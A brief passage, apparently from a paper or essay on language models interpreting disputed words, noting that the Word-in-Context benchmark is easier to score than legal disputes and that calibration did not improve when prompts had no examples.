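Word-in-Context is also easier to score than a legal dispute, because its questions have agreed answers. Calibration gained nothing when the prompt contained no examples, which is the setting closest to a typical chatbot query about a disputed word.
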